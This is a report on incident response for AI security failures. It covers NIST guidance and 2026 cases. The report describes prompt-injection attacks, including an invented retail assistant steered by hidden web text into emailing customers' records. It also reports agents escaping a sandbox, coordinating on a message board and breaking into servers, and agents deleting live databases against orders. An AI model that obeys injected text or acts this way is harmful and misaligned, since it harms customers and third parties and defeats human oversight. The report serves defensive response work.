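# Incident Response and Lessons Learned for Novel AI Security Failures

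## AI security incidents and how organisations respond to them

An AI security incident is an event that compromises an AI system, or in which an AI system compromises other systems or data or exceeds the limits set for it. Examples include a thief copying a company's model, or an AI model escaping its test environment and breaking into a server on the open internet. Incident response means detecting the incident, stopping it from spreading, repairing the damage and changing whatever allowed it. Organisations have done this for conventional computer systems for decades, and responders to AI incidents start from the same procedures.

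A few technical terms recur in this report. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data so that the model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the model will read it, such as in a web page or shared document, and the model follows that text as though its user had written it. Developers test agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments meant to keep agents from reaching anything real.

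### From weakness to incident

An assistant that reads a firm's incoming mail and can send replies has a vulnerability if it obeys instructions hidden in a message. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. (Publicly known vulnerabilities in ordinary software usually have a catalogue number, the CVE identifier.) A hazard is broader, covering any state of affairs that could plausibly lead to harm, with or without an attacker. The firm creates a hazard when it gives the assistant standing access to a payroll folder that the assistant never needs. If a hidden instruction then directs the assistant to forward the payroll file to an outside address, and a mail filter blocks the message, the firm has had a near miss, an event that did no harm but could foreseeably have become an incident. Without the filter, the file would have left the firm and the event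 would have been an incident.

The line between a near miss and an incident is less clear than this example suggests. US federal law defines an incident as anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or an information system without lawful authority, or any violation, or imminent threat of violation, of security policies. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the main US guide to the subject, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts that definition. Under it, the blocked email may already be an incident, since only a single filter kept the payroll file from leaving the organisation. Yet guidance on AI agents that US agencies issued in October 2026 has a separate heading for near misses, which covers events with a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent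 risk" of becoming an incident, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Two careful organisations could therefore classify the same event differently, which would make their incident counts less comparable.

Nelson and colleagues define two terms broader than "incident". An event is any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is any event with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure counts. Analysts decide which adverse events meet the organisation's criteria for an incident, and their declaration starts the formal response.

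### NIST's two working categories

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan tasked NIST with bringing AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams. NIST held a workshop on this on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. Raunak and Cihon opened the workshop by proposing two categories (*AI Incident Management*, 2026).

In one type of incident, called "AI under attack", an adversary compromises the security of an AI system. Examples include prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft, compromise of the system's supply chain or cloud infrastructure, and membership inference, in which an attacker works out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data. The working definition comes from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership between the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and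 industry. It defines an AI cybersecurity incident as anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the security of an AI system, of any other system that the AI system enables or creates, or of information stored on any of them. Security here means that unauthorised people cannot read the data (confidentiality) or alter it (integrity), and that the system works when its users need it (availability).

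The other category, "misuse or malfunction", is much more mixed. It covers harm from the use or failure of an AI system when nobody has compromised the system's own security. Raunak and Cihon include a criminal who uses a model to help make a bioweapon, a state that runs hacking operations through several accounts with an AI provider, a model that invents facts, a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how the task is measured.

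This division works well for a poisoned dataset or an invented fact, but less well for agents. If an attacker uses prompt injection to take over an agent, and the agent then breaks into a third party's systems, the AI is first the target of an attack and then the means of one. An agent under test might also escape its sandbox and break into someone else's server without any attacker involved. Because nobody has compromised the AI system, this event falls under misuse or malfunction, alongside invented facts, even though the server's security team sees an ordinary break-in. US agencies have since named such uninstructed breaches "control incidents". The term "AI security incident" as defined above covers both of these agent cases and everything under "AI under attack", but excludes the invented facts and encouraged delusions.

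Other speakers at the workshop classified incidents differently. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, grouped them by the role AI plays: as the target, as a deceiver (a more convincing phishing email, or a decoy that a defender sets for intruders), or as a force-multiplier for either side. He noted that deception falls outside the JCDC definition, and asked what guidance fits a case in which only the attacker uses AI. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves the US intelligence agencies, divided incidents by intent, listing data poisoning and model theft as intentional, and discrimination, user error and "unauthorized decisions" as unintentional. The schemes diverge on the bioweapon case, which is plainly intentional but which Raunak and Cihon class as a malfunction.

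### "Super intelligence" and the renamed centre

On 29 September 2026, while NIST was still working on the results of its workshop, President Trump signed an executive order under which federal agencies use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the text. The new term has the same scope as the old one, since the definition quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* applies SI to the technologies that the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence.

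In a federal document, an "SI agent" is any AI agent, including a mail assistant. Readers may misread the term because "superintelligence" ordinarily means a hypothetical machine that surpasses human beings in every domain. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the official term more aspirational than accurate.

According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, agencies do not have to revise earlier publications, and statutes keep the term "AI" for now, so both "AI" and "super intelligence" are in use. For example, NIST held a workshop on "AI Incident Management" in May and published the findings in November as *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*, the title given in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A responder who searches for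 only one term will miss documents filed under the other.

The NIST centre that evaluates the most capable models has changed its name twice. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that it began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ExecutiveGov.

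### The response cycle in SP 800-61 Revision 3

NIST has published guidance on incident response since 1991. It first issued its standard guide, Special Publication 800-61, in 2004, and released a second revision in 2012 and a third in April 2025. The 2012 revision described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which fed its findings back into preparation. In the 2025 revision, Nelson and colleagues explain why this model became outdated. In 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow in scope, and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Now they are frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

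Revision 3 therefore arranges the work under the six Functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk that many organisations already use.

| Function | What the organisation does | Phase in the 2012 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets its security strategy, expectations and policy, and monitors them | Preparation |
| Identify | Works out its current risks; collects and ranks improvements | Preparation, with improvement running through all later phases |
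| Protect | Runs safeguards against those risks | Preparation |
| Detect | Finds and analyses possible attacks | Detection and analysis |
| Respond | Acts on an incident it has detected | Containment, eradication and recovery |
| Recover | Restores the systems and operations affected | Containment, eradication and recovery |

Govern, Identify and Protect go on all the time, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response itself. The larger change in Revision 3 is that NIST makes improvement a standing category within Identify, which draws on lessons from every other activity, whereas in the old cycle lessons came at the end. A team that works out on the second day how an intruder moves through the network should often share that immediately with its own people, and sometimes with others, without waiting for recovery to finish.

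Nelson and colleagues also deliberately left out the details of response, because these vary so much between technologies and change so often that it no longer seemed feasible to keep them in a single static publication. They say those details belong in an organisation's own procedures, especially in playbooks, which are prepared sequences of response steps for one type of incident. They concede that nobody can write a procedure for every situation and suggest starting with the most common types of incident. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that an organisation knows which types are common.

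### Precedent in a ransomware case

Organisations responding to ransomware can draw heavily on the experience of earlier victims. Suppose criminals use a stolen password to enter a manufacturer's network, copy its files, encrypt the originals and demand payment. Nobody at the firm has dealt with such an attack before, but many people elsewhere have.

The alarm comes from software that compares activity on the firm's machines with signatures, which are patterns that analysts extracted from earlier attacks. Feeds and sharing forums supply firms with threat intelligence, or processed information about attackers and their methods, which keeps those patterns current. Nelson and colleagues rate threat intelligence a high priority for incident response. It can also expose activity that would otherwise seem benign. For example, opening thousands of files at night is odd behaviour for an account,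 but it is probably an attack if it comes from an internet address that appeared in last week's bulletin.

The responders then classify the incident as ransomware so that the firm can use the right playbook. Nelson and colleagues list ransomware as an incident type, alongside data breach, account takeover and denial of service. Public knowledge bases also describe the tactics, techniques and procedures of known attackers, so a responder who recognises one technique has a fair idea of what to look for next, such as an attempt to destroy the backups.

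Staff follow the playbook to contain the attack. They move infected machines to an isolated network, and they know from the firm's policy who may order a critical service to shut down. If the firm has rehearsed, its suppliers also know what to do. The team must still judge whether to watch the intruders for a while to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay gives an attacker time to gain further access or compromise other systems. The team also needs to know what traces the attack leaves so that it can search for them on machines that look healthy, where an attack it has underestimated can continue unnoticed.

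For recovery, the firm restores its files from clean backups, changes passwords and fixes the vulnerability the attackers used. Nelson and colleagues note that if a highly sophisticated intruder's full methods stay unknown, an organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system. This matters for novel incidents because responders may know little about the attack. As recovery winds down, the team holds a lessons-learned meeting on what happened, what people did and how well it worked. It may also share the attackers' techniques with its industry's information-sharing centre so that other organisations can use them in later incidents.

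A 2026 incident at CISA shows what can happen when one of these supports is missing. On 15 May the agency learned from a reporter that keys to its government cloud accounts were in a public code repository. The researcher who found them had sent nine notification emails without an answer. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), CISA later acknowledged that it had no playbook for incidents involving the cloud or the code-hosting site GitHub and had lost time early on writing one. It lacked this playbook even though Nelson and colleagues recommend its published playbooks as examples. Replacing the keys also took longer than the agency expected, though it attributed this to the complexity of its systems. Leaked keys are a familiar kind of accident, so CISA could at least draw on the experience of organisations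 that had already dealt with one.

At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon showed the Revision 3 diagram of the cycle and asked whether existing guidance was sufficient for AI systems and whether the resulting incidents were "any different". NIST concluded in its workshop report that life cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI, according to a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST now plans to revise SP 800-61 again. Japan's AI Safety Institute similarly argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately address decisions whose rationale nobody can observe or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. It adds that responders who cannot tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more of a system than they need to.

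## Why many AI security incidents have no precedent

Responders may have no earlier case to consult for four reasons. The failure may work in a way nobody has seen before (a new mechanism). An AI agent may use a familiar method that only human intruders had used before (a new actor). A similar failure may have happened elsewhere, but to a system whose model, data and setting were so different that nobody notices the resemblance (an unrecognised repeat). Or it may have happened elsewhere and the victim never published it (an unpublished repeat). These categories are provisional, do not come from a published taxonomy, and can overlap. The distinction matters because a shared record of past incidents would help in some of these cases but not in others.

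### Four kinds of missing precedent

In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's mail to answer questions, send out private data. The user did not have to click anything, because Copilot retrieved the email while working on the user's own request. A conventional playbook for malicious email starts by finding out who opened the attachment or clicked the link, but here nobody did either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, classes this one as a demonstrated exploit because nobody documented harm to a customer. Researchers already knew that hidden text could redirect an assistant, so the mechanism was newer to response teams than to specialists.

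*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT in which investigators made the model stray from its normal answers and reproduce parts of its training data, including phone numbers and email and physical addresses. In most data breaches, someone enters a system and copies a file, but here the data came out in the model's replies, so responders had no stolen file to trace and no intruder's account to close.

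New actors are easier to understand but still awkward to handle. One of OpenAI's agents got into Australian government health portals, including one for Medicare statistics, and the government began investigating in September 2026. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation offline, using a browser with a saved sign-in to the portal's restricted area. Agents built on five current models used the sign-in to enter that area in 14 of 15 runs. They never entered it in 30 runs of a control version that lacked only the hazard identified in the report as the cause.

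Misuse of a saved sign-in is an old problem, and security teams know how to find it in access logs and cancel the session. They have much less experience with an intruder that has no criminal motive and whose operator never asked it to break in. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into another company's servers, was largely this kind of intrusion. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, called it the "first publicly documented fully autonomous attack".

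A widely reported failure at Replit, which offers a coding agent, is an example of an unrecognised repeat. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr, during a code freeze, although the user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. The report attributes the deletion to the agent's development work sharing a database with the live site. Any software engineer would recognise that problem, even though an AI agent destroying a company's data against orders sounds like a new kind of event. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction, current models wiped the live database's records in about half the runs when running the software's tests touched that database. When the tests used a temporary database, the records stayed intact in all 15 runs.

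In a separate incident, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran a command that removed DataTalks.Club's live infrastructure. The model, tool and victim differed from those in the Replit case, and the agent removed cloud infrastructure instead of database records. A responder could easily miss that both agents were able to destroy a live system while working.

Unpublished repeats are hard to document. In *Position*, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) compared nine collections of AI incidents and found only one that used anonymous reports. It held 32 incidents and was the only collection they knew of that focused on AI security. Its cases include the reverse engineering of existing models, which a database that draws on news coverage would probably never record. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, since the details that explain an attack on a model may also be trade secrets. The MIT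 AI Risk Repository, a research project that classifies AI risks, stated in slides for the NIST workshop in May 2026 that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, although nobody can know how many. Late disclosure also hides incidents for a time. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed some failures in their evaluations only months after they happened.

### What a shared repository could cure

At the same workshop, Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, proposed a mandatory repository under federal oversight, with an anonymous reporting channel for engineers. Such a repository could directly help with incidents that seem new only because earlier cases were never published, provided that victims contribute quickly. Existing sources do not fill this gap. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, summarise three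 workshops that NIST held in 2025. One participant complained that incident monitoring was "so dependent on news coverage", and another did not know where to report a model's behaviour rather than a traditional vulnerability.

A repository could also help people recognise repeat incidents, but only if its records contain the right details. After the loss of a cloud server, a search for "Replit" will find nothing useful, but a search for agents that could reach live systems during development work might find both cases. Bieringer and colleagues explain that AI records need more context than CVE entries because whether an attack works on a model may depend on its architecture, weights and settings, which companies are often unwilling to share. Weaknesses in AI models are also often well known already, while nobody knows whether attackers have exploited them in practice, so records should describe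 the exploit in more detail than the weakness.

A repository would help less with incidents involving new actors, because existing catalogues already describe stolen credentials and software flaws. It would mainly add information on how agents behave once they are inside a system. When an incident involves a new mechanism, a repository cannot help the first victim, but it can ensure that the second has a precedent.

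### Technical sources of novelty

Much of the difficulty is that a model's failure usually depends on what surrounds the model. An agent that deletes too much is a nuisance in a folder of test files but a catastrophe in a folder that links to customer records. Wang and colleagues measured this dependence with 108 replications of 96 incidents, each paired with a control that lacked only the hazard blamed in the original report. Agents made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of runs without it. A record that names the model but omits the hazard therefore leaves out most of what the next responder needs. Monitoring tools also transfer poorly from one use to another for this reason. Participants in the 2025 NIST workshops said they could not easily build common tools because different uses needed such different measurements.

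The system can also change between the incident and the investigation. Many firms rent access to a model that its developer runs. If the developer retrains or replaces the model, the firm's assistant behaves differently even though the firm's own code and instructions have not changed. If the developer does not announce the update, the firm's change log contains nothing to explain the difference. Rao and colleagues report that organisations struggle to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before using them. Turri adds that the response to an incident can itself go wrong, for example if a new filter blocks one failure and causes another. Incident records therefore go out of date quickly, because this year's model may not react to an injected instruction as last year's did.

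Even an unchanged system can behave differently on two identical runs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In an agent, small differences grow because each action changes what the agent sees next. Results vary even on simple tasks. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), researchers had eight models classify each of ten incident reports three times. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, repeating its own classification 94% of the time on average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. Responders therefore need to replay an incident repeatedly. About half of the runs in the Replit reconstruction did no damage, so a team that tried it once could have concluded that the report was false or that its repair had worked.

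Finding the cause is harder still. In conventional software, investigators can often trace a bad result to a faulty line of code. A model's weights contain no such line, and nobody can yet read them to find out why the model did what it did. Microsoft explains in its post *Incident response for AI* that harmful behaviour can emerge from a combination of training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's input and the documents the system retrieves. Investigators may narrow down these factors without ever isolating one defect.

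Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. A firm that rents its model normally has neither the training data nor the weights, so it is worse placed than the teams that succeeded. In her In-Q-Tel slides, *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) says that understanding the cause of an incident can take weeks. She therefore recommends that before deployment, every AI system have a short-term containment plan that sets out what to do with the system during those weeks.

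New capabilities also create failures that earlier systems could not have had. An agent with a command line can delete a database, which a chatbot that only produces text cannot do. Agents that can write to the same storage can also pass each other information. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did this when they set up a message board before the Hugging Face break-in. Wang and colleagues counted 13 agent incidents without an adversary in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an adversary rose only from 50 to 59. Wider use of agents and greater press interest probably account for part of the increase, so the figures do not show that each agent has become more dangerous.

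The evidence linking capability or autonomy to harm is weaker than it first looks. In Kumar and colleagues' main sample, 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems involve real harm, compared with 8% of those on assistants. But they warn against attributing this difference to autonomy, because the mix of real events and researchers' demonstrations differs sharply between the groups. Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, since many harmful systems served a single narrow purpose. Her cases come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that covers all kinds of harm, including wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, so they are weaker evidence about agents with access to passwords and servers.

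### How many incidents had an attacker

The threat intelligence and attack signatures that helped the manufacturer in the ransomware example describe attackers, so they are of little use in an incident that has no attacker.

The best-known older figure comes from a 2021 analysis by In-Q-Tel and bnh.ai, which used public media reports of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021. Brennen reports that 95% of them were unintentional, meaning that no attacker was involved. This figure is now mainly of historical interest, partly because it predates today's agents. The analysis may also have counted failures outside security. bnh.ai's *AI IR Checklist Identification* includes discrimination and the lack of any way for consumers to appeal a decision, and if the 2021 analysis used a similarly broad definition, many of its incidents would not concern a security team.

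A newer count seems to reverse the result, but the malicious actors in it mostly used AI against other people and rarely targeted the AI itself. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the entries in the AI Incident Database by cause. It classes 51% as intentional and attributes 57% of the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors. Of the 426 incidents with malicious actors in the full dataset, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems in the tracker was to generate deepfake videos. The MIT AI Risk Repository cautions that a language model assigns the labels and that voluntary reporting skews the sample. *RiskNet* (2026) is a dataset of incidents from news reports, and 9.09% of them are security vulnerabilities of AI systems or attacks on those systems.

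Two catalogues restricted to agent-related events are more informative for incident response, although they differ in the share of harmful incidents that had no attacker. Wang and colleagues studied 72 incidents with real-world harm, of which 62 (86%) had no attacker. Kumar and colleagues record real harm in 184 of their 487 entries, and 87 of those 184 (47%) were safety failures that no adversary had triggered. The gap is largely due to scope. Wang and colleagues include an event only if an agent based on a language model took the decisive action through a tool, while Kumar and colleagues also include cases in which the AI was the target or a person acted on its output. Both catalogues depend on which incidents became public, and Kumar and colleagues say that theirs cannot show how often agents fail.

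Even at the lower figure, a team that begins by looking for an intruder will often be looking for someone who does not exist. Defences can also assume an attacker. Protection against prompt injection usually works by detecting injected instructions, and Wang and colleagues' replications without an attacker contained none. Yet those replications caused more harm on all five models than the ones with prompt injection.

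### The dispute over whether these incidents are new

Many security practitioners think the novelty is overstated. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, described the incident as "a sandbox with a hole" in a system that nobody seemed to be watching. Jen Waltz, who runs a security consultancy, said in the same article that AI had not invented a new class of attack and had simply carried out old ones at speed. OpenAI's own report, published about a month later, supported them on monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not given its internal tests the safeguards it uses for its products, and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted by IANS, called OpenAI's failure to add monitoring after the first warning signs "nothing short of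 negligence".

Mogull's own organisation, the Cloud Security Alliance, takes a less reassuring view. Its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) argues that basic security hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents and that traditional detection and response tools work poorly against them. It lists signs that distinguish agents from human intruders, including many parallel actions, pointless repetition and routes through a network that a person would not choose. An analyst trained to follow one intruder's plan step by step could easily misread this activity.

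Microsoft holds that the response cycle still applies but fails at particular points. In its view, a team still needs one person in command, still stops the harm before it can fully explain it, and still tells people honestly what it does and does not know. The cycle fails when the team tries to replay the event, find a single cause, assign the incident to a category or prove that the repair works. Records are also often thin, because many AI systems keep few logs to protect users' privacy. NIST reached a similar view in its workshop report. Microsoft's post draws on the company's experience and gives no case histories or measurements, but the experiments on variation between runs and on hidden objectives support two of its main points.

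The practitioners' argument is most convincing for new actors. The agents in the Medicare reconstruction needed only a saved sign-in, and access controls can keep agents as well as people away from one. The argument also explains how unrecognised repeats arise. Wang and colleagues advise developers to keep credentials for live systems out of an agent's reach, which would have been good advice for human staff decades ago. The argument works much less well for new mechanisms. Copilot is supposed to read email, so ordinary monitoring would probably not have flagged its retrieval of the malicious message. ChatGPT likewise released training data through the same channel as every other answer.

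Microsoft's account fits those cases better. A firm can cut off an assistant's access to mail within minutes, long before anyone understands the attack, but repair is harder. Hoffmann notes that an effective patch may not exist, may cost too much, or may weaken the model elsewhere, and that a defence against one attack often fails against others of the same type.

The account also helps explain unrecognised repeats, in which an agent reacts unusually to an ordinary hazard. Wang and colleagues left the hazards in place but followed each tool output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. This cut harm to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%. No conventional playbook would include this remedy, and responders would have to test it again on every new model.

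The practitioners are largely right about how the agent incidents of 2026 could happen, while Microsoft is more useful for explaining why responders struggled with them. Neither can say much about similar incidents that were never published. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", and its critics called it an old attack, but both were judging by the public record. Whether it had a precedent depends partly on what other laboratories had seen in their own tests and not yet disclosed.

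## Responding when an AI system is attacked

Specialists have known about prompt injection for years, but ordinary response plans are still poorly suited to it. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that such plans assume that a system behaves the same way every time, that its flaws can be patched, and that the evidence is in system logs and disk images. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, published one of the more detailed attempts to adapt these plans, the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The framework keeps the response cycle of SP 800-61 and describes what each phase requires for language models, for systems that look up documents, and for agents.

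Kyriakos Lambros of the security vendor Zenity also argued for keeping the existing cycle when he spoke at NIST's workshop in May 2026. The abstract of his talk, in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, names four places where the cycle "cracks" for agents:

- Signs of an attack move into the model's reasoning, where ordinary monitoring does not look.
- Containment has to act on an agent's permissions instead of on a segment of the network.
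- Recovery has to produce evidence for the people who oversee the system, as well as a repair.
- Forensic work collapses unless the organisation captured, before the incident, what it needs to reproduce the event.

Lambros contributes to CoSAI, so his list is not an independent check on its framework.

### A support assistant that leaks customer records

Suppose a furniture retailer runs a customer-support assistant on a model it rents from a developer. The assistant can search the web, look up orders, start a return and send email. It saves useful web pages to a searchable document index, which it consults before answering, and keeps notes on past conversations in a memory.

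A customer asks how to fix a wobbly table. The assistant opens a page on a repair forum, where an attacker has hidden instructions in white text on a white background. In them, the attacker tells any AI reader to look up the 300 most recent orders and email the customers' names, addresses and phone numbers to an outside address. The assistant does so, then gives the customer correct advice about the table and saves the forum page to its index.

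### Logs and credentials before the incident

The retailer's ordinary logs show that its web gateway fetched a forum page and that its mail server sent a message. The assistant routinely fetches pages and sends messages, and nothing in those logs connects these two events. CoSAI lists further records that an AI system should keep, several of which would establish what happened.

| Record | What the retailer would learn from it |
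|---|---|
| Prompt and output text | The customer asked a harmless question and got a correct answer |
| Retrieved documents | The assistant read a page with a hidden instruction |
| Tool calls | The assistant looked up 300 orders and sent an email |
| Identity | Which account the assistant used |
| Model name and version | Whether the developer has changed the model since |
| Session identifier | The page, the lookup and the email belong to one conversation |

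The retailer needs a copy of the page as well as its address, because the attacker can later delete the hidden text. CoSAI also recommends counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If a conversation about a table suddenly took in 300 orders, its token count would be unusually high.

In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) reports that many of the customers his team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) helps with security incidents lack prompt logs, histories of model versions and traces of agents' decisions. He writes that this evidence does not exist unless it is collected before the incident.

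Saul sees a similar gap in credentials. AI systems use service accounts, access keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories responders rely on. The retailer's assistant, for example, has a mail account and a key to the order database. If nobody has listed them, the team cannot tell what else the assistant could have reached, or which services will stop when the key is cancelled. He recommends giving every such credential a human owner and rehearsing how to revoke it.

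Fuller logs create a privacy problem because they collect more of customers' personal details. MeriTalk reports that participants at the NIST workshop saw a conflict between keeping prompts and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. CoSAI recommends putting privacy controls on prompt logs and deciding at the design stage how long to keep them. Saul's rule of thumb is to keep them for at least as long as the organisation usually takes to detect an incident. If the retailer deletes its prompt logs after one week and complaints arrive after three, the investigators will have very little to work with.

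### Detection and triage

A conventional team watches for malware, strange logins and connections to known bad addresses. The assistant triggered none of these alarms because it used a valid account and a mail service it was supposed to use. The retailer might first hear of the leak from customers who have been phoned by fraudsters with details of their orders. Its analysts would then probably look for a stolen password. Japan's AI Safety Institute (2026), in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response*, warns that many AI incidents first look like ordinary security incidents, and that only later analysis reveals the link to AI.

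CoSAI recommends automatic checks, including classifiers that flag suspicious conversations, alerts on unusual token use and comparisons with normal behaviour. People should also review a sample of high-risk operations. A support conversation normally touches one customer's records, so the retailer could set a simple rule to flag any that touch more. The lookup of 300 orders would then raise an alert within minutes, even if nobody had seen that hidden instruction before.

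Lambros's point about reasoning concerns the steps between the customer's question and the email, including the model's intermediate text and its choice of tools. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop wanted telemetry from these steps because monitoring networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injection entirely. In the example, such records could show that the assistant switched from table repair to exporting customer data just after it read the forum page.

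However, the model's text is weaker evidence than its tool calls. CoSAI describes a demonstration against ChatGPT in which the injected rules included an order not to reveal them. An attacker could similarly tell the assistant to describe the export as routine quality control, but the tool log would still record 300 lookups and an outside address.

Analysts also have to protect their own tools. If an investigator asks an AI system to summarise the assistant's logs, that system reads the attacker's instruction too. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools and suggests running them in isolated environments.

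Once the alert arrives, the team confirms that this is a security incident, estimates whose data and which components the attack affected, and sets a priority. CoSAI's catalogue of 20 incident types lists this kind of attack as indirect prompt injection, and the lost records also fit its entry for data leakage. The team should note both types, since a playbook for the injection may not cover the leak.

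CoSAI tells teams to weigh severity, reach, legal exposure and the effect on customers, but sets no deadlines. RockCyber, a consultancy, recommends also checking how independently the system acts, because this determines how fast harm grows and how much of the response people can handle. The retailer's assistant sends mail without human approval, so it could leak more records every time a customer's question leads it to the page. For deadlines, RockCyber points to a playbook from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The playbook allows one hour for a critical incident and up to a week for a low-risk finding, and ranks confirmed data theft as most severe. However, it is still an early draft, numbered version 0.0.0, and OWASP wrote it for a slightly different problem, malicious add-ons to agents.

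### Who decides

CoSAI offers a sample chart of responsibilities that organisations can adjust. In the chart, an incident commander is accountable for declaring the incident and taking a model offline. An AI engineer carries out both tasks and leads the technical investigation. Before the model goes offline, the commander consults the legal team, which is accountable for what the organisation tells outsiders. Microsoft says the commander need not be the deepest technical expert, as long as everyone understands who has the authority to decide.

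CoSAI's chart leaves out whoever runs the affected business. This is a serious omission, because shutting down an AI system can harm the business. Saul describes customers who improvised containment and did more damage than the attacker had. They stopped an agent partway through a task and corrupted the systems that depended on it, or isolated a document store and took down a live service. If the retailer shuts down its assistant while it is processing returns, some customers may get no refund and others may get two. Saul therefore wants organisations to write down, for each AI component, the ways to contain it, the harm each would do to the business, and who may accept that harm. For the retailer, that person would probably be the head of customer support.

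The retailer also depends on the model's developer. CoSAI makes developers and hosts responsible for the model's basic robustness, its safety training and the infrastructure it runs on. Firms that build on the model are responsible for their own prompts, filters, monitoring and incident detection. This division seems reasonable, but the retailer may need the developer's records to learn whether the model had changed that week. The retailer has no right to those records unless its contract grants one.

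### Containment by permission

A conventional plan would disconnect the infected machine, but the assistant's server is not infected, and other copies of the assistant may be running elsewhere with the same account. Disconnecting all of them would stop customer support. Blocking the attacker's email address would help only until another page contained a different one.

Under the adapted plan, the retailer revokes the assistant's permission to send email and look up orders in bulk, and switches off its web search. The assistant can still answer questions from the product manuals. Lambros calls this containment on authorization scope, and ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants reached a similar conclusion. An agent can reach many connected services, so isolating a single host may leave the other services exposed.

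CoSAI varies the steps according to which part of the system the attack has reached.

| Part | Contain | Eradicate | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Filter inputs and outputs, limit access, or switch to an earlier version | Remove poisoned training data; retrain or keep the earlier version | Test accuracy, robustness and bias before full release |
| Document index | Quarantine the source or remove the entry | Have a person review and delete bad entries | Rebuild the index from the checked documents |
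| Agent's memory | Isolate the session and block the suspect entries | Delete or correct the entries | Reset the agent's state if the attack changed how it plans |
| Agent's tools | Disable tools and tighten permissions | Replace keys and close the route the attacker used | Restore functions in stages under closer monitoring |

For a basic language model, CoSAI also suggests lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. This makes the answers more consistent, but it is hard to see how it would stop the model from following a hidden instruction.

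Guidance conflicts on the order of these steps. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies of the memory, index and model before containment starts, while Microsoft recommends stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. This matters most for an agent's memory, because wiping it can destroy the only evidence of what the attacker planted. The retailer can avoid most of the problem by cancelling the mail permission immediately, which erases nothing, and copying the memory and index before cleaning them.

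### Eradication and recovery

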